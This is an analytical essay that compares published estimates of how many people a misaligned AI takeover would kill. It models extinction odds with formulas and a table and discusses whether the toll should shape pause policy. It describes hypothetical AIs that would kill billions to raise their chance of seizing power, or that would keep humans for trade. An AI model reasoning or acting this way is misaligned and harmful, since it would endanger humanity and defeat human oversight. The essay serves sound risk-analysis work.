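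Levin thinks partial survival needs an AI that cares just enough to keep some humans alive but too little to avoid killing billions. That range is wide, though. Suppose killing billions would raise an AI's chance of taking over by one percentage point. Any weight on human survival between about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and 0.01 would lead it to kill them and then build shelters for the rest. The largest weight in that range is 500 million times the smallest.

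This reply is a better argument that a remnant would survive than that half of humanity would. Levin groups a tiny remnant with extinction, whereas Greenblatt counts it as survival, so they partly disagree about what counts as survival. The reply also doesn't address another of Levin's arguments, that a rogue AI may not be rational enough to weigh galaxies against human lives at all, since today's models often misbehave when they lapse into delusion or a malicious persona. Such an AI might try to kill everyone even at great risk to itself.

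### Other estimates

In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano estimates a 50% chance that a takeover would kill billions. This is the same number as Greenblatt's, but it measures something different. If "billions" means at least two billion, Christiano's estimate is consistent with an average death toll of anywhere from about 12% to about 62% of humanity, depending on how many people die in takeovers that reach that threshold and how many die in those that don't.

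Soares is much less hopeful. In 2023 he was about 90% confident that slight caring would fail to save people, and in his 2025 reply to Greenblatt he still expected that caring to become distorted. He also thought the sale of human minds to aliens was too specific an outcome to be given a high probability. Both men agreed that a takeover would permanently ruin humanity's future even if people survived.

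Greenblatt later became slightly less optimistic. In a comment under his notes, he put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive at about 35%. He gave about 75% to the claim that trade would provide such a motive, as long as the AIs cared about acausal trade and nobody paid more for a different outcome. He raised the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to 35%, but kept the chance of something like extinction at about 25%. (In another comment he put slight kindness at about 50%, which gives some idea of how firm these numbers are.)

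If the two motives are independent and the conditions on trade hold, the chance that at least one applies is 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or about 84%. Most of that comes from payment, and the total is close to Greenblatt's original 85%. But he accepts that the motives are correlated. If humans who thought carefully would not rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both rescuers and kind AIs.

Raymond Arnold thought no one should put the chance that niceness would save humans above about 25%, and his own estimate was much lower. He allowed at most 50% for trade, and said he would go below 1% if not for doubt about his own reasoning. He argued that possible buyers want many different things, and that a stored copy of humanity would appeal to more of them than a living population would. Another reader put the chance that the AIs would have any reason to care at only 10–15%, mostly because of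 possible trade with aliens.

Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humanity will probably survive with a tiny share of the universe and never get more. He thinks training on human writing could make AIs care about humans roughly as much as humans would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources. In a later discussion he put extinction at 15–30% and gave permanent disempowerment about nine tenths of the remaining probability, or 63–77%. These figures cover every way advanced AI might develop, including a gradual loss of power without a coup.

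A commenter objected that Nesov's outcome depends on a fragile balance, because humans would die out if AIs valued them a little less and would get real power if AIs valued them a little more. The earlier figures make the balance look less fragile, since preserving Earth takes less than a billionth of an AI's resources, while giving humans a real share of power might take a tenth or more. But humanity's survival in Nesov's sense needn't include anyone now alive. He grants that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

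### Changing the inputs

Greenblatt's list of obstacles covers impatience, competition and neglect, but not an AI that stops caring after it reflects on its values. We can add that possibility. Let *p* be the chance that AIs have some motivation to spare humans when they take over, and *r* the chance that it lasts until they can act on it. Suppose that everyone dies if the motivation is missing or has gone, and that if it lasts but proves too weak, many people die but not all. With Greenblatt's other figures unchanged,

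chance of extinction = 1 − 0.912*pr*

expected share of people who die = 1 − 0.588*pr*

The 0.912 is the chance that neither the takeover itself nor hostile AIs cause extinction (0.95 × 0.96). The 0.588 is the value at which Greenblatt's inputs give his total of 50%. Each cell below gives the chance of extinction, followed by the expected share of people who die.

| Chance that a motivation exists | It is certain to last | 80% chance that it lasts | 50% chance that it lasts |
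|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 22%, 50% | 38%, 60% | 61%, 75% |
| 50% | 54%, 71% | 64%, 76% | 77%, 85% |
| 35% | 68%, 79% | 74%, 84% | 84%, 90% |
| 12% | 89%, 93% | 91%, 94% | 95%, 96% |

Even modest doubt about whether the motivation lasts changes the result a great deal. Someone who accepts all of Greenblatt's figures but gives the motivation a 50% chance of lasting should expect extinction. The bottom row, which is close to the sceptical reader's estimate, is about as pessimistic as Soares. Even if the motivation were certain to exist and to last, the formulas would give a 9% chance of extinction and an expected death toll of 41%, because a weak motivation can't prevent killing during the takeover and is sometimes too weak to save people afterwards.

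The 35% row uses Greenblatt's later figure for the AIs' own concern and assumes that nobody would pay them. Adding a separate 75% chance that someone pays, and assuming that this motive always lasts, gives a chance of extinction of about 24% if the AIs' own concern is certain to last and 32% if it is certain to disappear. Without any payers, those chances are 68% and 100%. Whether an AI's concern lasts is therefore close to decisive for someone who expects no outside payment, but matters fairly little to someone who shares Greenblatt's confidence in trade.

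All these numbers are judgements. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so there is no data for calculating a survival rate, and the table only shows what follows from guesses. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity. A scientist writing in Scientific American reported that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. He and two colleagues doubted that such predictions were much use for making policy, and decided to work out in detail how an AI could cause extinction. Such work could improve estimates of deaths during a takeover, but it is little help in predicting what an AI would want once it had won.

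### Would a different answer change policy?

Levin agrees with Greenblatt that, for most worldviews, little turns on how many people a takeover would kill.

Wei Dai, another participant in the 2023 debate, worried about how ordinary people would react if they heard that a takeover meant a 50% chance of death and a 50% chance of a long and pleasant life. That might not seem so bad to them compared with a long halt in AI development, during which many of them would die of old age. He suggested that "misaligned AI kills everyone" might be a reasonable simplification for many audiences. Christiano answered that the simplification was wrong, and that a 50% chance of killing everyone was "practically as alarming" as 95%.

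Dai's worry has some force for people who care only about those now alive. Roughly 8% of them would die of other causes during a ten-year halt. I assume that advanced AI would otherwise have prevented all of those deaths, which is generous to the case against a halt. The halt then saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of takeover by more than 8% divided by the share of people a takeover would kill. That threshold is about 9 percentage points if a takeover would kill 90% of people, 16 points if it would kill half, and 32 points if it would kill a quarter. The death toll could therefore change the decision for someone who thought a halt would lower the risk by 10 or 20 points, but not for someone who expected a much larger reduction.

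It matters far less to anyone who also values future generations or self-government. Nesov expects humanity to survive but still favours a lasting pause, because humans who waited even a thousand years before building superintelligence could end up with far more than the small share he expects AIs to leave them. He adds that if humanity could coordinate a pause, it could probably manage most of the other dangers it might face during that time, since it would also be the cause of nearly all of them.

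The cause of the deaths may matter more to policy than the total number. Greenblatt notes that some measures could save lives even if they didn't prevent a takeover in the long run. For example, better defences against engineered pandemics could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts, and might make mass killing a less useful strategy for an AI that was still too weak to ignore people.
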